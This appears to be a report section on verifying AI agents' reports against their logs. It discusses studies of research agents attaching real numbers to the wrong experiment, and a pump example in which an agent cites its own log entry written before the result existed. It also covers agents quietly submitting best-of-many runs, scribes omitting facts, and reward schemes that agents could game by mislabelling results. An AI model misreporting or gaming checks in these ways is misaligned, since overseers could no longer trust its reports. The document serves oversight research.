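### A log entry with enough detail to check

Suppose the agent's report states that the repaired pump's peak temperature in its heat test was 71.5 °C. The log contains these entries:

| Entry | Time | Author | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 | 10:02:51 | Test rig | Pressure test, run 1: peak temperature 71.5 °C, pass |
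| 158 | 13:40:22 | Agent | "The repaired pump passed its heat test, with a peak of 71.5 °C" |
| 160 | 13:47:09 | Test rig | Heat test, run 3: peak temperature 88.0 °C, pass |

A search for "71.5" finds entries 131 and 158, but neither supports the claim. Entry 131 is a real measurement from a different test. Entry 158 matches the claim almost word for word, but the agent wrote that entry itself, nearly seven minutes before the rig recorded the heat test's result. The correct figure is 88.0 °C.

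A checkable citation would read "entry 160, test rig, 13:47:09, heat test, run 3, peak temperature 88.0 °C". The program uses the entry number to find the entry. The entry's author is the test rig, so the figure didn't come from the agent. The test, run and field names show what the number measures, and the time shows whether the result existed when the agent reported it.

A program can compare each of these details with the log if the agent also states its claim in a fixed form that includes the test and the run. If the claim is an ordinary sentence, a reader still has to work out that "the repaired pump" refers to run 3. The logging system must record the author and the time itself, because an agent that can edit the log can change those too.

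### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

AI research agents often report a number that comes from a different experiment, run or measurement than the one they describe. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, October 2026) examined papers that nine agents had written about fifteen open scientific problems. The agents had run their own experiments, and the benchmark's creators had released the agents' files. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of numbers from 18 papers. Of the 211 numbers given as results, 158 came from the experiment the paper described, 47 came from a different experiment, run or measurement, and 6 had no source in the files.

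Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the files but described something else. The share is about 81% after adjusting for how the researchers drew the sample. One paper reported that a method increased the number of quantum logic gates by a factor of 1.57, but the files contained 1.57 only as a time in seconds. Another paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that score belonged to the method it was meant to beat.

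A program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a program that also checks what each number measures. It searches only result files and logs, not the agent's prose, notes or code. An early version also searched copies of the finished paper, so a number could be confirmed by the same paper it came from. The researchers noticed this and excluded the copies.

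For each number, the program finds entries with the same value after rounding. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label the entry:

overlap = shared words / (√(different words in the two texts together) × √(different words in the paper's text))

The program repeats this with ten slightly different values as decoys. It certifies the number if the overlap is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. The decoys guard against false matches in files with so many similar numbers that almost any value would have a plausible match.

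The program would still certify the false claim about the pump. Apart from numbers, units and minor words, the claim contains "repaired", "pump", "peak", "temperature", "heat" and "test". Entry 131 contains "pressure", "test", "run", "peak", "temperature" and "pass". They share three words out of nine, so the overlap is 3/(√9 × √6), or 0.41. No other entry is close to 71.5, so every decoy scores zero. One different word changes the meaning but barely affects the score, as with the missing "not" in an approximate match.

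The program did better on the real papers. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 came from the right source. But it certified only about a third of the numbers it should have. In two samples of the numbers it did not certify, 57% and 72% were traceable. An overseer should therefore send uncertified numbers to a person instead of treating them as false.

Given the same evidence as the program, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 recognised more of the traceable numbers (95%) but also accepted more of the unsupported ones (19 of 53, compared with 7). Of the 129 numbers that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, the program and the model both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. An overseer could accept the numbers that both accept and have a person check the rest.

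The result also depends on which numbers are checked. The benchmark's own judge applied only two or three tests of this kind to each paper, and it rated the papers by Claude Opus 5.5 highly. But the program certified 14% of the numbers in those papers, compared with 63% and 76% for two OpenAI agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 reported its headline results correctly but that much of the rest was hard to trace, though they haven't confirmed this. An overseer can guard against this by picking numbers at random from the whole report.

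The study covers one benchmark, and members of the research team did the labelling, so the 81% may not hold elsewhere. Checking numbers also can't reveal results that an agent left out, since every number in the report could still come from the right run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, mentioning the selection only in passing or not at all.

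### Errors that leave nothing to quote

A review that counts only findings with a quotation will tend to miss omissions. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), a census of medical notes, shows how different the results of strict review can be for omissions and for other errors. It tested three commercial AI scribes, which turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note. The scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations, all recorded with actors or scripted for research.

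Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for errors and flagged 5,898 candidates that it considered important enough to check. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. After this process, 618 candidates remained.

| Kind of error | Candidates | Survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 97 | 24.6% |
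| Omission | 1,284 | 78 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 46 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 25 | 4.5% |

A reviewer can prove that a note has the wrong dose by quoting both the doctor and the note. In one consultation, the doctor recommended up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note listed 500 mg four times a day. In another, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note left out the diagnosis. A reviewer can quote the doctor, but has to read the whole note to show that the diagnosis is missing.

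The difficulty of proving an absence doesn't fully explain why only 6.1% of omissions survived the panel's review, because two other kinds of error survived even less often. Those errors also depend on judgements, such as where a sentence belongs. Among the candidate errors that the panel rated as highly important, omissions survived about as often as errors in general (15.3% and 15.7%). A model reviewed 40 rejected omissions and found that the panel had rejected 26 because the fact was unimportant or didn't belong in such a note, and 10 because the note stated it elsewhere.

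The reviewers' instructions also had a very large effect on how many candidates they accepted. In a sample of 1,295 candidates, one model accepted 9.3% when told to refute anything it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to read like someone informally checking the note before signing it. So the 6.1% doesn't mean that the other 94% of proposed omissions were false, and it doesn't measure how often scribes leave things out.

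A low count of omissions therefore doesn't show that a system leaves little out. Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified errors in the census, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers, although those audits also covered different products. A rule that required a quotation from the note would exclude every omission. If the rule also accepted quotations from the consultation, a program could confirm that the doctor had mentioned the diagnosis, but someone would still have to check that the note didn't express it in other words.

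AI judges are also poor at noticing omissions. A companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), altered one fact in a note and tested whether judges rated the altered note below the original. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight kinds of judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or changed content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. The researchers think that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to examine.

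The model did better when it first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. A program that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with the same instructions caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions, and they failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another.

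A reviewer of the pump report could similarly list every test in the log, with its entry number, and look for each one in the report. A program could then check the log entry cited for each omission. A person could read a random sample of the log to estimate how many tests the reviewer left off the list.

### Quotation checks as a training reward

A developer could reward an agent when the citations in its report pass these checks, or reward a reviewer for each finding with a valid quotation. Experiments with GopherCite and SelfCite showed that rewards can improve how a model quotes and cites documents. Rewards are less certain to have this effect with logs, where the agent writes some of the evidence itself.

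Rewarding an agent just because its numbers appear in the files would do little good, since most of the unsupported numbers in the research papers also appeared there. Rewarding word overlap could encourage agents to label their results clearly, which would make the results easier to trace. But an agent that writes its own labels could also learn to mislabel results, such as by calling a pressure test a heat test, so the labels would have to come from a system that the agent can't change.

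Penalising an agent for every number the program fails to certify would also be a mistake. Most of those numbers were traceable, so the penalty would fall mostly on supported numbers. The agent might learn to report fewer numbers.

If a developer rewarded a reviewer only for findings with quotations, the reviewer could learn to look for wrong doses and ignore missing ones. A scribe trained against that reviewer would then do better to omit a dose it was unsure of than to risk getting it wrong. The developer could counter this by including notes with known omissions in the reviewer's training data. Fox and colleagues tried something similar with a program that rewrites a judge's prompt to improve the judge's score. The program came up with the method of listing facts and checking each one on its own. It changed the judge's instructions rather than training the model, but the result suggests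 that examples with known omissions can teach a judge to look for them.

Developers can also prevent many of these errors without training. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend having software insert each number into the report directly from the result files, and expect this to remove most of the misattribution they found. The agent could still choose the wrong entry, but if the software also copied the entry's label, the pump report would read "pressure test, run 1: 71.5 °C", and a reader could see the mistake without opening the log.
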